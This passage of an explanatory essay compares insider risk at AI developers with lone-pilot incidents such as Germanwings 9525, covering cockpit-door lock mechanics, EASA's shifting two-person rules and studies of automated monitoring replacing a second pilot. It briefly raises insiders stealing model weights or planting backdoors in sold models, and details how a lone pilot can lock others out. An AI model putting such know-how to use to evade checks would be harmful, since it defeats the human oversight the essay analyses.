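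### How common is insider harm?

Four incidents at three companies are far too few to estimate a rate. The count also depends on what qualifies as an incident. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, accusing the engineer of taking confidential material about Grok before leaving for OpenAI. If the accusation is true, that would be a fifth incident. In 2026, The Next Web reported that Taiwanese prosecutors had detained an Nvidia employee in a chip-smuggling investigation, but that is a different problem because it involves chips rather than models.

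The known cases are also unlikely to be typical. Ding uploaded files from China and pitched to investors under the company's name. Grok's odd answers appeared in public. The ByteDance intern allegedly disrupted colleagues' work. Each case left evidence that others could find, which a careful insider would try to avoid. Companies may also deal quietly with the insiders they catch, because disclosure is embarrassing and could help the next insider.

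If the public learns of half of all serious insider incidents at AI developers, four known incidents suggest a total of about eight. If the public learns of one in fifty, they suggest about 200. These cases give little basis for choosing between the two estimates. Calculating a risk per employee from either one would also require knowing how many people had the relevant access and for how long, which developers do not publish.

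A rising number of cases would also be hard to interpret, because better monitoring finds more cases even if no more occur. Attempts that a second person prevented would rarely become public, so a list of known incidents makes checks look less effective than they are.

None of the four incidents involved an insider stealing a leading model's weights or planting a backdoor in a model that went on sale. Both would be difficult to detect, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has done either.

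## Who should be able to open the cockpit door?

Aviation's record is much fuller. On several flights, one pilot was alone behind a locked cockpit door when something went wrong, and investigators can reconstruct some of these flights to the second. Two of these pilots flew their aircraft into the ground, another had a seizure, and another fell asleep. In each case, a colleague outside tried to get in.

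After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required cockpit doors that could withstand gunfire, grenade fragments and people trying to force their way in. *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), by France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, states that these rules were based on the assumption that the threat came from outside the cockpit. Regulators planned for pilots who collapsed but did not fully consider a pilot who meant harm.

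### How the lock works

According to BEA, the cockpit door of the Germanwings Airbus A320 locks with three electrical catches as soon as it closes. Anyone in the cockpit can open it by turning a handle. There is a keypad outside the door, and between the pilots' seats there is a switch with three positions: UNLOCK, NORM and LOCK. The switch springs back to NORM when the pilot lets go. Airlines can adjust some of the settings, so other aircraft may differ.

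A pilot coming back from the toilet enters a routine code on the keypad. The code only sounds a buzzer in the cockpit for one second. The pilot inside can look at a camera image of the area outside and then hold the door switch at UNLOCK. If the pilot inside does nothing, the door stays locked.

The crew can then try an emergency code, which is meant for situations such as a pilot collapsing. The code makes the buzzer sound continuously for 15 seconds. If nobody inside reacts, the door unlocks for five seconds, and the person outside has to push it open before it locks again.

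A pilot can refuse entry by moving the switch to LOCK during those 15 seconds. This disables the keypad for five minutes, even for the emergency code. The pilot can also select LOCK before anyone has asked to enter, and each new selection restarts the five minutes. One conscious pilot can therefore keep everyone else out for the whole flight.

Many aircraft also have a manual lock in case the electronic one fails. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, reviewed these locks in July 2015. Its *Task Force on Measures Following the Accident of Germanwings Flight 9525* cites data from ten European airlines suggesting that crews use the manual lock on about one flight in 250,000. The lock does not comply with the rules for a sudden loss of cabin pressure, or for a crash landing that leaves the pilots incapacitated behind a jammed door. Regulators accept it because such events are so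 unlikely, but they had not fully assessed how a pilot might deliberately misuse it.

| Feature of the door | What it protects against | What it exposes the aircraft to |
|---|---|---|
| Locked unless a pilot opens it | An attacker in the cabin | A lone pilot who is asleep or unconscious |
| Emergency code with a delay | A lone pilot who cannot respond | An attacker who has obtained the code, if nobody inside refuses in time |
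| LOCK position | An attacker who has obtained the code | A lone pilot who means harm |
| Manual lock | Electronic failure, or a dangerous colleague who knows the codes | A lone pilot who means harm, or a crew that nobody can reach after an accident |

Lengthening the delay gives a busy pilot more time to look at the camera and refuse entry, but it also keeps help out for longer if the pilot has collapsed.

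The hardest choice is whether anyone outside the cockpit should be able to overrule a conscious person inside, which this door does not allow. AI developers face a similar choice when they decide who can use bypass access (the emergency route around normal approvals) and whether one person can block it.

### Two pilots who locked their colleagues out

Germanwings flight 9525 was flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf at 38,000 feet when the captain left the cockpit. Twenty-nine seconds later, the co-pilot changed the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet, the lowest value it accepts. The aircraft descended steadily for ten minutes and hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

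The co-pilot may have rehearsed this on the outbound flight that morning. While the captain was out of the cockpit for about four and a half minutes, the co-pilot selected 100 feet several times, then returned to a normal setting. Controllers had already told the crew to descend, so the flight path probably looked ordinary, and French controllers' screens did not yet display the altitude a pilot had selected.

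On the return flight, people on the ground noticed the problem before the captain did. About three minutes into the descent, a controller called to ask what altitude the crew had permission for. The control centre called eleven times in all, and military controllers three times. Nobody answered, and the people on the ground had no other way to stop the descent.

The captain, or someone else outside, first used the keypad a little over four minutes after the captain left. The cockpit recorder picked up the one-second buzzer, then calls on the interphone, knocking and finally violent blows on the door. BEA reports no second buzzer, although entering the emergency code should have set one off for 15 seconds. Most likely, the co-pilot had selected LOCK, which disabled the keypad. Selecting it once, just after the first buzzer, would have disabled the keypad for five of the remaining six and a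 half minutes.

Half a minute after that first request, the aircraft was still at about 25,000 feet. If the emergency code had overridden the co-pilot's lock, the captain might well have got in six minutes before the crash. But a hijacker who forced the code out of a flight attendant could get into any cockpit with such a door.

A very similar crash had happened almost 16 months earlier. In November 2013, the co-pilot of LAM Mozambique Airlines flight 470 went to the toilet, leaving the captain alone. According to BEA's summary of the case, someone then selected a new altitude three times, so that the autopilot flew the aircraft towards the ground. The voice recorder captured repeated knocking and calls from people trying to get in. The aircraft crashed in Namibia, killing 33 people. Namibia's final report is dated March 2016, a year after the Germanwings crash, so European regulators did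 not have its full findings when they might have been most useful.

A flight attendant in either cockpit could have turned the handle and let the other pilot in, even with the switch at LOCK. But the attendant would have had to realise what was happening and get to the door without the pilot stopping them.

### Two pilots who could not answer

A lockout can happen without bad intent. On a Transavia flight in 2012, the captain came back from a break and got no response, because the co-pilot had fallen asleep. The captain eventually got in and the flight ended safely.

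A more serious case occurred on 17 February 2024, on a Lufthansa flight from Frankfurt to Seville with 205 people on board. *Technical report IN-001/2024* (2024), by Spain's accident investigators, CIAIAC, states that the co-pilot had a seizure 36 seconds after the captain left for the toilet. The seizure was too sudden for the co-pilot to warn anyone, and the autopilot flew the aircraft unsupervised for about ten minutes.

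During the first 46 seconds, the co-pilot involuntarily switched off one of the flight-control computers, changed the weather radar's setting and pressed the right rudder pedal. The aircraft rolled five degrees before the autopilot corrected it. This autopilot disengages if a rudder pedal moves more than ten degrees from its set position, which takes between 450 and 500 newtons of force. The co-pilot pressed with 488 newtons, and the autopilot stayed on, though probably by a small margin.

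Controllers called three times to hand the flight over to the next sector, and nobody replied. Then another Lufthansa crew contacted the next sector, and the controller mistook it for the silent flight, so controllers missed a sign that something was wrong.

The captain returned after about eight minutes and entered the routine code up to five times, thinking at first that the code was mistyped or that the co-pilot was busy. A flight attendant called the cockpit but also got no answer. Almost two and a half minutes passed before the captain tried the emergency code. Twelve seconds later, before the timer ran out, the co-pilot, pale and sweating, opened the door by hand. The captain took over and landed in Madrid.

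Dieter Scholz, an aircraft engineer who annotated a copy of the Spanish report, points out that the radar control is close to the door switch. If the co-pilot had knocked that switch to LOCK instead, the emergency code would presumably not have worked for five minutes. Pilots are supposed to select LOCK deliberately, but a pilot having a seizure can also move the switch by accident.

The co-pilot had a valid medical certificate, and the seizure was the first sign of a neurological condition. Spain's aviation medical service told the investigators that an examination could have detected the condition only if the co-pilot had already shown symptoms. Better screening would therefore not have helped. CIAIAC concludes that a second person in the cockpit could have recognised the seizure quickly, alerted the crew and opened the door.

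Lufthansa had once required that. It told the investigators that it dropped the rule after concluding that flights were no safer with it.

The autopilot might not stay engaged next time. In European incident reports from 2019 to 2024, CIAIAC found three other flights on which a pilot suddenly became incapacitated and involuntarily moved the controls. On two of them, the movement disconnected the autopilot. Both pilots were in the cockpit on all three flights, and the healthy one took over at once.

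### When the second person could not help, or was the danger

Germanwings showed the danger of locking a crew member out of the cockpit, but a JetBlue flight in March 2012 suggests that a crew member outside should not always be able to get in. As the aircraft climbed out of New York, the captain began to talk incoherently about religion, shouted at air traffic controllers over the radio and told the first officer that they were not going to Las Vegas, their destination. The captain then abruptly left for the toilet.

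The first officer had already suggested inviting in another JetBlue captain, who was travelling off duty, and a flight attendant brought that pilot to the cockpit. When the disturbed captain came back and tried to enter a code, the door stayed shut, which EASA's task force credits to the manual lock. Passengers held the captain down until the aircraft landed in Texas.

So being able to lock a colleague out of the cockpit contributed to 150 deaths in 2015 and may have saved an aircraft in 2012. The lock worked the same way both times, but the outcome depended on which pilot was inside. On the 2012 JetBlue flight, the first officer also had help from an off-duty pilot, who could share the work of flying and landing.

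A captain who gets back into the cockpit may still be unable to save the aircraft. On EgyptAir flight 990 in October 1999, before airlines fitted reinforced doors, the captain left a relief co-pilot alone at the controls. Someone disengaged the autopilot and the aircraft pitched down. The captain returned and tried to pull the nose up, repeatedly asking the co-pilot to "pull with me", while the co-pilot kept commanding the nose down. The aircraft climbed briefly, then crashed into the Atlantic, killing 217 people. Investigators never established why the co-pilot did this, and Egyptian authorities disputed the American finding that the co-pilot's actions caused the crash.

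BEA lists two older cases in which another pilot was present from the start. In 1982, the captain of a Japan Airlines flight, who had schizophrenia, pushed the nose down just before landing while the co-pilot tried to pull it up. In 1994, the captain of a Royal Air Maroc flight deliberately flew into the ground. Neither co-pilot could stop the captain, despite being trained and having a full set of controls. A flight attendant without controls would probably have even less chance once an aircraft was diving near the ground, although a slow descent from cruising height leaves more time.

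The extra person in the cockpit can also be the danger. In October 2023, an off-duty pilot riding in the spare cockpit seat of Horizon Air flight 2059 reached for the handles that are used to shut off fuel to both engines in case of fire. The two pilots stopped him and got him out of the cockpit, and the flight diverted to Portland, Oregon. He later said that he had taken psychedelic mushrooms about two days earlier and believed he was dreaming. He was allowed in the cockpit because he was an airline pilot, and the same background would qualify someone to serve as the second person.

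Two working pilots against one intruder were enough on that flight. With one of them in the toilet, the odds would have been worse.

The most recent case was on 30 September 2026, on a Flydubai flight from Dubai to Tel Aviv with 174 people on board. *In-flight attack on FlyDubai pilot puts aviation security measures under fresh scrutiny* (Metz, Yamat and Marcelo, 2026) reports that the co-pilot allegedly stabbed the captain in the cockpit, that the aircraft plunged dangerously and that passengers intervened. Reserve crew on board then landed it safely in Saudi Arabia, according to *A pilot brawl, then a rapid descent* (The Irish Times, 2026). Several countries were still investigating in early October, and the motive was unknown.

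The Levant Files' *Flydubai Cockpit Crisis* (2026) relays a passenger's account that the wounded captain opened the cockpit door to let people in, which may have been decisive. If the account is right, having two people in the cockpit did not prevent the attack, but it left someone inside who could call for help. The captain still needed to reach the door. The passengers could then physically intervene, which neither a code nor an air traffic controller could have done.

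Eyal Hulata, a former Israeli national security adviser, told Metz and colleagues that until this attack, a threat from a pilot or crew member "was not considered a likely scenario". That is surprising eleven years after the Germanwings crash, but it may reflect how security agencies divide their attention between passengers and crew more than what aviation regulators knew.

### Europe recommends a second person, then changes its mind twice

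Keeping two people in the cockpit began as protection against hijackers. After September 2001, airlines wanted someone to check who was outside the door so that a pilot wouldn't have to leave the controls, and cabin crew did this until cameras made it unnecessary. Some airlines in Europe and North America still kept two people in the cockpit after installing cameras.

On 27 March 2015, three days after the Germanwings crash, EASA recommended that airlines reassess the risks of a pilot leaving the cockpit and, based on that assessment, keep at least two authorised people inside at all times or find an equivalent safeguard. The recommendation was not legally binding, but many airlines adopted it quickly. CIAIAC reports that others fiercely opposed it because they thought it created greater security risks than it removed.

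In July 2015, an EASA task force of 14 senior representatives of airlines, crew associations, medical advisers and authorities recommended keeping the advice and having EASA evaluate it after a year. Airlines in many countries had long used the procedure, and neither EASA nor the US Federal Aviation Administration knew of any incident it had caused. The task force also cited public confidence, which gives airlines a reason to like the procedure but doesn't show that it works. It saw more room for improvement in medical checks than in measures involving the cockpit door.

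A German government task force reached a similar view that November, concluding that the rule increased safety and that airlines could compensate for any new risks. The pilot and flight attendant unions on the task force disagreed and suggested that airlines could abolish the rule.

EASA then ran a public online survey from January to March 2016, and 3,784 people and organisations from 56 countries responded. Individual pilots provided 86% of the answers, and 1,461 responses came from Germany. EASA (2016) therefore also analysed a smaller, weighted sample of 268 responses. It included every answer from the 87 airlines, 22 national authorities and 65 trade associations, and sampled 50 pilots, 35 cabin crew and nine others.

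Of those 268 respondents, 81 considered the measure effective and appropriate, 165 did not, and 22 had no opinion. The most common objections concerned security, followed by new safety risks, extra work and stress for cabin crew, and distraction. When EASA asked for alternatives, respondents most often suggested better medical and psychological examinations and support from other pilots.

The survey is good evidence that the rule was unpopular but weak evidence that it didn't work. The question combined "effective" with "appropriate", so someone who thought the rule would work but wasn't worth its drawbacks had reason to answer no. EASA itself warned that the results might not represent the sector. Most of the original respondents were pilots, the group the rule was meant to keep under observation. They know best how distracting a visitor in the cockpit can be, but they may also dislike a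 measure that treats them as a possible threat.

On 21 July 2016, EASA replaced its advice with a bulletin recommending that airlines assess the risk themselves and decide whether they needed a second person in the cockpit (EASA, 2016). It suggested that airlines consider how they screened pilots, how stable their employment was and whether they could get psychological support. EASA relaxed the advice even though it stated in the bulletin that it had no indication that a two-person requirement created risks greater than that of a deliberate lockout.

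Germany's airlines dropped the rule in April 2017. Australia followed EASA's approach in 2018 and left the choice to its airlines. After the Lufthansa seizure, CIAIAC recommended that EASA tell airlines about the incident so that they could reassess the risk, but it did not recommend that EASA make a second person compulsory.

EASA went further on 18 May 2026, when it restored two-person occupancy as its preferred approach. EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) lists four incidents associated with a pilot being alone in the cockpit: Transavia, LAM Mozambique, Germanwings and Lufthansa. Two-person occupancy remains a recommendation because EASA did not think the risk justified a binding safety directive.

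### Does the second person reduce the risk?

The German airlines' association made perhaps the clearest case against the two-person rule. It argued that the rule gave more people access to the cockpit and meant opening the door more often and more obviously, which could help an attacker get in. The association counted 1,074 hijackings since 1931 but only four pilot suicides, according to DW's *Germany does away with 'two-person' cockpit rule* (2017). A flight attendant sitting in the cockpit also can't help passengers in an emergency.

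The rule should be judged by how many extra hijackings it would cause, not by the large number of past hijackings. Suppose the rule would have prevented all four suicides and hijackings are equally deadly. It would then do more harm than good if it increased hijackings by more than about 0.4%. That is a low threshold, so the airlines' concern is reasonable.

But the count starts in 1931, and most of those hijackings happened before reinforced doors existed. Many hijackers also wanted money or a flight to another country and did not try to kill everyone on board. The number of suicides depends on the definition. BEA found 12 accidents and incidents between 1980 and early 2015 in which a crew member acted deliberately, may have done so, or was affected by a mental disorder. That list covers more than suicides, but it suggests that four is towards the low end.

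The pilot has to open the door to leave, with or without a rule. If the flight attendant enters as the pilot goes out and leaves when the pilot returns, the number of openings need not rise much, although each may take longer. The airlines' argument is stronger if the exchange is slow or follows a pattern that passengers can easily recognise.

Australian airlines raised further objections after doing their own risk assessments, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *CASA Tells Airlines to Decide Future of “Two in the Cockpit” Practice*. They found that the rule had a limited deterrent effect and did not reduce risk any further. The second person might distract the pilot or accidentally touch a switch, and flight attendants who do not understand how pilots control an aircraft might overreact to something normal. The airlines accepted that a second person could help if the pilot became incapacitated,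 but judged that the new risks outweighed this benefit.

Australia's airlines and EASA now differ mainly on that judgement, and neither side seems to have measured the risks directly. The airlines' assessments identify plausible ways for things to go wrong. EASA relies on the experience of countries that require two people in the cockpit, such as the United States, China and Japan, and of European airlines that chose to do so. It concludes that the policy has not introduced risks greater than that of a lockout. A long period without reported harm is reassuring, but if a flight attendant nudged a switch or briefly distracted a pilot, the incident might never be reported.

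How much a second person would deter a suicidal pilot is even less certain. BEA thought that someone's physical presence might interrupt a suicidal person's narrowed thinking and so prevent an attempt. The Germanwings co-pilot waited to be alone on both flights that morning, which suggests that another person's presence mattered, at least to him. But a pilot may attack the flight attendant or wait for another opportunity, and the Japanese and Moroccan cases show that some pilots act in front of colleagues.

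Opponents of the rule usually want to deal with the pilot's illness earlier. Two weeks before the Germanwings crash, a doctor diagnosed a possible psychosis in the co-pilot and recommended hospital treatment. None of his doctors told the authorities, and he did not pass every sick note on to the airline. Pilots who had flown with him in the preceding months reported no concerns. Better medical reporting might well have kept the Germanwings co-pilot on the ground, but it would not have detected the Lufthansa co-pilot's condition.

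BEA considered three changes to the door that might make the second person unnecessary: letting pilots back in with a fingerprint, giving a departing pilot a key that the person inside could not override, and moving the reinforced door so that the toilet was on the cockpit side. It recommended none of them, concluding that "a door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides". BEA judged that the changes would either weaken protection against attackers, which it considered the greater threat, or add cost with little or no security benefit.

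The third design looks the most promising for cases where the pilot at the controls is incapacitated, because the other pilot never passes through the reinforced door and so can't be locked out by it. The airline would lose a passenger toilet, and probably some seats if it had to fit a replacement elsewhere. The design wouldn't do much to stop a pilot from doing harm during the minute or two when the other is in the toilet, but the other pilot could at least return to the controls.

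EASA's 2026 reasoning is mainly about pilots who become ill. The agency says the measure is intended to prevent a loss of control when a lone pilot is incapacitated. It also lists the two deliberate crashes, but treats mental health checks and psychological support as the main response to them. EASA's reversal is therefore better evidence that a second person helps when a pilot collapses than that a second person can stop a pilot who means harm.

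That also makes the reversal less dramatic than it seems. In 2015, the immediate concern was preventing another crash like Germanwings, and a flight attendant in the cockpit offers at best partial protection against a determined pilot. By 2026, EASA was also asking how to reach a pilot who has had a seizure, which only requires someone inside to notice and open the door. EASA calls both incapacitation and deliberate acts very unlikely, though how often pilots become incapacitated also matters to proposals for flying with one pilot.

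### What the second person has to do

EASA wants at least two authorised people in the cockpit during flight, with at least one qualified pilot at the controls. The second person could be a spare pilot, a flight engineer, an air marshal or a cabin crew member, as long as the airline has trained them. A flight attendant in this role should normally have more than 12 months' experience with the airline. EASA advises against using the senior attendant, who would be needed in the cabin if an emergency began there.

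The second person operates the door until the absent pilot returns. They help keep anyone from interfering with or distracting the remaining pilot, or disturbing the switches and controls. They must also know when and how to raise the alarm, for example if the pilot collapses or there is a fire in the cabin. They must not sit in a pilot's seat unless qualified, which reduces the chance of their knocking the controls.

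Their training should cover communication in the cockpit, avoiding distraction, oxygen masks and what to do if a pilot is obviously incapacitated. Someone with this training could recognise a seizure, but would find it much harder to recognise that a calm pilot has selected the wrong altitude. EASA's minimum list of duties includes reporting an abnormal situation, but has no separate instruction for dealing with a pilot who is deliberately endangering the aircraft.

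EASA also asks airlines to make a pilot's absence from the cockpit safer. Airlines should specify when a pilot must not leave, for example when controllers are about to transfer the flight to another sector. They should also decide how the remaining pilot sets up the cockpit, including which automatic systems to have on and whether to wear a headset and an upper-body harness. A harness might limit how much a pilot having a seizure disturbs the controls, whether or not anyone else is there. To address the concern about hijackers, crews should plan breaks in advance and keep the door open as briefly as possible.

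The recommendation does not apply to aircraft without a spare cockpit seat, or to flights with fewer than two cabin crew. Taking the only flight attendant out of the cabin would leave passengers without help, so the exception makes sense. But it also means the smallest crews, which have the fewest people to notice a problem, do not get this protection.

Other airlines can ask their national authority to accept a different arrangement. They have to show, with a documented risk assessment and alternative measures, that it would be equally safe. The assessment should consider how crews enter and leave the cockpit, how much of the flying is automated and how well the aircraft withstands unintended movements of the controls.

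How much this exemption weakens the recommendation depends on what national authorities accept as equivalent. Lufthansa had also assessed the risk before its co-pilot's seizure and concluded that it did not need a second person in the cockpit. An airline making the same case today would have to explain what happens if a pilot has a seizure and pushes the rudder pedal slightly harder than Lufthansa's co-pilot did.

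## Can automation replace the second pilot?

EASA's advice on cockpit occupancy deals with toilet breaks of a few minutes. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed a more ambitious change, called extended minimum crew operations (eMCO), in which one pilot would fly the cruise alone for up to two and a half hours while the other slept. Long flights could then carry fewer pilots, and extra automation would make up for the sleeping pilot's absence. EASA commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as flying with two pilots, and in June 2025 the researchers concluded that nobody could yet show that it was.

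The researchers had to spell out what a second person does before asking whether a machine could do it. They also had at least a rough idea of how often the person at the controls fails, which AI developers lack.

### How often do pilots become incapacitated?

Medical incapacitation in flight is rare. *Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Roelen, Simons and colleagues, 2024) cites research on US airline pilots from 1993 to 1998 that found up to 0.45 cases per million flight hours. (The report's conclusion gives the figure per ten million hours, which looks like a mistake.) At that rate, an airline flying a million hours a year would have a case about every two years.

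In late 2023, the researchers surveyed European pilots and received about 6,300 usable responses. On average, respondents had taken control from a totally incapacitated colleague once every 10,000 flight hours, which is over 200 times the US rate. The survey probably overstates the problem, because pilots who have had this happen are more likely to respond and a few extreme answers can raise the average a lot. But respondents also counted colleagues who had fallen asleep, while the US figure covers only medical problems. The US rate is probably closer to the truth for sudden medical collapse, and the survey rate is probably closer for pilots being unable to do the job for any reason.

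The incapacitation rate also depends on how researchers measure it. Some divide the number of cases by flight hours, others by the number of pilots or by fatal accidents. One definition covers any change in a pilot's ability to function, while another requires the pilot to be out of action for at least ten minutes. Airlines do not systematically report partial incapacitation, in which a pilot can still do some tasks, so, according to Roelen and colleagues, no reliable data on it exist.

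Estimates by age are just as imprecise. For pilots aged 55 to 64, estimates of the chance of sudden and complete incapacitation run from 0.06 to 1.04 per million hours. The lower figure is based on cardiovascular deaths in the general population and the upper one on hospital admissions, both adjusted because airline pilots are healthier than average.

Better medical screening would help only to a limited extent. Between 50% and 70% of in-flight incapacitations have causes that a routine examination can't predict, such as stomach upsets, headaches and blocked ears. Examiners also miss at least half of pilots' mental health problems, according to Roelen and colleagues, because pilots hide them for fear of losing their licences.

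A second pilot mostly deals with milder trouble. Survey respondents had noticed subtle incapacitation in a colleague about once every 435 hours, and had taken control because of it about once every 1,667 hours. Of the 4,161 who described the problem clearly enough to classify, 39% mentioned fatigue, more than any other cause.

Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (single-pilot operations, in which one pilot flies the whole way), cite US accident data on pilot incapacitation from 1980 to 1989. On scheduled airline flights there were 51 incapacitations, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely every time. On charter and similar flights there were 32 incapacitations and 32 deaths, all in single-pilot operations. The contrast may exaggerate the danger of flying alone, since a lone pilot who faints briefly and recovers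 may never report it. Still, the airline record is strong evidence that having a second pilot protects against incapacitation.

### The 1% rule

Under the "1% rule" used by aviation doctors, a pilot may keep flying in a two-pilot crew if the estimated chance of medical incapacitation is no more than 1% a year. The usual derivation starts from a target of at most one fatal accident, from any cause, in ten million flight hours. Medical incapacitation should account for no more than 1% of those accidents, or one in a billion hours.

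1. A year has 8,760 hours, or roughly 10,000, so a risk of 1% a year is about one in a million per hour.
2. Incapacitation is most likely to cause a crash close to the ground. Take-off and landing make up about a tenth of a one-hour flight, so the risk of incapacitation at a critical moment is about one in ten million per hour.
3. The other pilot takes over successfully in 99 out of 100 of these cases, which leaves a risk of a crash of about one in a billion per hour.

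$$\frac{0.01}{10{,}000 \text{ hours}} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per hour}$$

The last factor, 1/100, comes entirely from the second pilot. The factor of 1/10 also depends on a second pilot, though less obviously, because a pilot's collapse during cruise is harmless only if somebody else can fly the rest of the way and land. Roelen and colleagues therefore credit the second pilot with the whole 1,000-fold reduction.

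With eMCO, both pilots would still be at the controls for take-off and landing, so the risk in those phases would stay about the same. Cruise would become more dangerous because the other pilot would be asleep if the lone pilot were incapacitated. If the chance of that is one in a million per hour, the automation and the waking colleague would have to prevent a crash in at least 999 of every 1,000 such cases to keep the added risk to one crash per billion hours. A modern autopilot may well be that reliable for ten minutes, although the one on the 2024 Lufthansa flight probably came close to disconnecting.

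The calculation also assumes that the second pilot can reach the controls. The captain of the Germanwings flight could not, so the factor of 1/100 did not apply.

Medical rules would have to change before airlines could use eMCO. European rules allow pilots aged 60 or over to fly commercially only as part of a multi-pilot crew, and many younger pilots have certificates that are valid only when they fly with a qualified co-pilot. Roelen and colleagues expect current rules to exclude both groups from eMCO. Simons and Maher (2025) also argue that eMCO would need a new way of assessing medical risk, but this is not an independent opinion because Simons also worked on the EASA study.

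### How the study compared one pilot with two

Researchers from the Dutch and German aerospace centres carried out most of the study between 2022 and 2025. They first described how two pilots today coordinate a flight, control the aircraft's movement, manage its path and deal with contingencies. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Zon and Roelen (2025) then examined what would change in scenarios such as a fuel leak or a storm ahead if one of the pilots were asleep.

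In many scenarios, the main change was that nobody would check the lone pilot's decisions. Zon and Roelen therefore require an aircraft system or a procedure that does what the second pilot did. Similarly, before replacing a colleague's review with software, an AI developer could list everything the colleague notices, blocks or takes over, then check whether the software does each at least as well.

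Before a solo stretch, the crew would confirm that the autopilot was on and that they expected no serious fault or bad weather, and would discuss where to land if something went wrong. In an emergency, the lone pilot would call the other, who might be groggy from sleep inertia for up to 35 minutes after waking. European guidance already lets one pilot in a two-pilot crew nap for up to 45 minutes and then take 20 minutes to recover, so eMCO would greatly extend an existing practice.

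### Ten pilots and an engine fire

*Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025) describes a test of the effects of sleep inertia in an Airbus A320 simulator. The researchers planned to recruit ten crews but got only five crews of two. The pilots arrived at three in the morning after an average of 3.6 hours' sleep. The captain then flew alone while the first officer slept in the cockpit.

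For three of the crews, the researchers closed the destination airport 67 minutes into the solo stretch, so that the captain had to wake the first officer. Three minutes later, they simulated an engine fire. The other two crews completed the rest period and faced the same problems after the first officer had time to recover.

Both groups took about a minute to press the engine's fire button and similar times to release the extinguishers. But one of the three first officers woken early did not feel fit to act, so the captain had to do both pilots' tasks and check the work alone. With so few crews, the similar times are weak evidence that sleep inertia is harmless, and the case of the first officer who couldn't help is at least as informative.

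Flying alone was also tiring. Four of the five captains reported high fatigue, though they weren't allowed coffee or food, which would normally help. Captains were reluctant to wake the first officer, even after realising that the airport closure required it.

### The closed airport

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) tested nine two-pilot crews in an Airbus A350 simulator in September 2024. In one scenario, a passenger became ill, seemed to recover and then had a medical emergency. Meanwhile, Lisbon, the most likely place to land, closed because of strong crosswinds. The captain was out of the cockpit for the single-pilot part of the flight, so the other pilot had to decide when to ask for help.

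Four of the nine lone pilots called the captain back after the first or second report from the cabin. The other five waited until a doctor on board asked for an immediate landing. Those who called early tended to have less work, because they could share the decisions. Some pilots said they would probably wait even longer on a real flight, since waking a colleague disrupts the planned rest. A lone pilot therefore has a reason to delay asking for the check that eMCO is supposed to keep available.

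One of the pilots who waited turned towards Lisbon without noticing that the airport had closed. After the captain returned, they went through the facts, options and risks together, realised the mistake and chose Faro instead. The detour would have added only a few minutes, but the crew would have had a much harder time if they had not discovered the closure until the approach.

Zon and Roelen take this to show how vulnerable decisions are when one pilot makes them alone. It illustrates the risk well, but one error in nine runs is too little to give a useful error rate. Second pilots can make the same mistake. In another crew, it was the returning captain who first chose Lisbon, again without noticing the closure. Working through the decision together may matter more than having another person there. Software that compared the chosen airport with current closures could have caught both errors.

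In the other A350 scenario, two hydraulic systems failed one after the other. The lone pilots' median rating for mental demand was 7.9 out of 10, compared with 3.0 in the medical scenario. Two pilots rated the hydraulic scenario 10 and two rated it zero, so some pilots evidently find flying alone in an emergency much harder than others do.

The researchers told the returning captains to only observe for the first 15 minutes, to allow for sleep inertia. Six of the nine started work too early in the hydraulic scenario, as did five in the medical one. The captains had spent the break awake in a briefing room or coffee bar, so the rule may have seemed pointless. But Zon and Roelen expect pilots to break it on real flights too, particularly in an emergency. They add that people are poor judges of their own sleep inertia, so a captain who feels ready may still be a poor check on the other pilot.

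### What a replacement would have to match

Zon and Roelen conclude that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated" for eMCO, though they do not claim to have shown that it is more dangerous. The main obstacles are sleep inertia, cross-checking and detecting when a pilot is incapacitated. The burden of proof is on those who want to remove the second pilot.

A monitoring system would have to detect incapacitation as well as a colleague does. That benchmark is important, but the evidence for it is old. In a 1971 study that simulated subtle incapacitation, the other pilot took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice, with an average of 90 seconds. A colleague can also notice sweating or an odd remark and ask what is wrong.

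No single sensor can do all this. Sunglasses and changing light can interfere with eye-tracking cameras, and movement can disturb heart monitors. A sensitive system raises many false alarms, while a less sensitive one may warn too late. At the US rate of medical incapacitation, even one false alarm per 1,000 flight hours would mean more than 2,000 false alarms for each real case. Pilots might also object to constant medical monitoring, and European privacy law may prevent it.

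Boeing already has a simpler system, which displays a message if the pilots have not touched certain controls for a set time. But in the cruise, a healthy pilot may have no reason to touch anything for a long time. Roelen and colleagues suggest considering a switch that the pilot must press regularly, like the dead man's switch on a train. These switches can also fail, as in a 2003 Australian rail accident where the foot pedal stayed down even though the driver was incapacitated. Pilots may also learn to press a switch without thinking.

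Cabin crew could check on the lone pilot every 15 minutes, which would probably reveal a complete collapse but might miss confusion. If the pilot collapsed just after a visit, nobody would know for almost 15 minutes. Many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

A system may not always need to match the 90 seconds. In the cruise, with a reliable autopilot, a delay of a few minutes usually does no harm. The exceptions are emergencies such as a sudden loss of cabin pressure, after which people at 35,000 feet typically have 15 to 30 seconds to put on oxygen masks before they can no longer do so. Several manufacturers already have systems that make the aircraft descend automatically in that case. A confused pilot who keeps giving commands is harder to handle, because the aircraft may carry them out.

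Roelen and colleagues also propose that, to be certified, the monitor should fail to detect incapacitation at most about once in 100,000 flight hours. If this refers to actual cases that the system misses, the standard is weak for medical collapse. The US rate of medical collapse is already about 20 times lower, so an aircraft with no monitor would pass. The standard would be demanding only for fatigue and the other common problems.

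Cross-checking is probably harder to replace. Zon and Roelen say a replacement should perform at least as well as a second pilot, but they found no technology or procedure that does. Aircraft systems can check some predictable tasks, and the lone pilot has to check everything else. Someone who has misunderstood the situation is likely to misunderstand it again when checking their own work.

Their judgement dates from June 2025, and AI systems have improved a great deal since. A newer system might well catch more bad decisions, but it would still have to meet the certification standards for airliners. Crews can also come to trust automation too much.

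### Deliberate harm and other gaps

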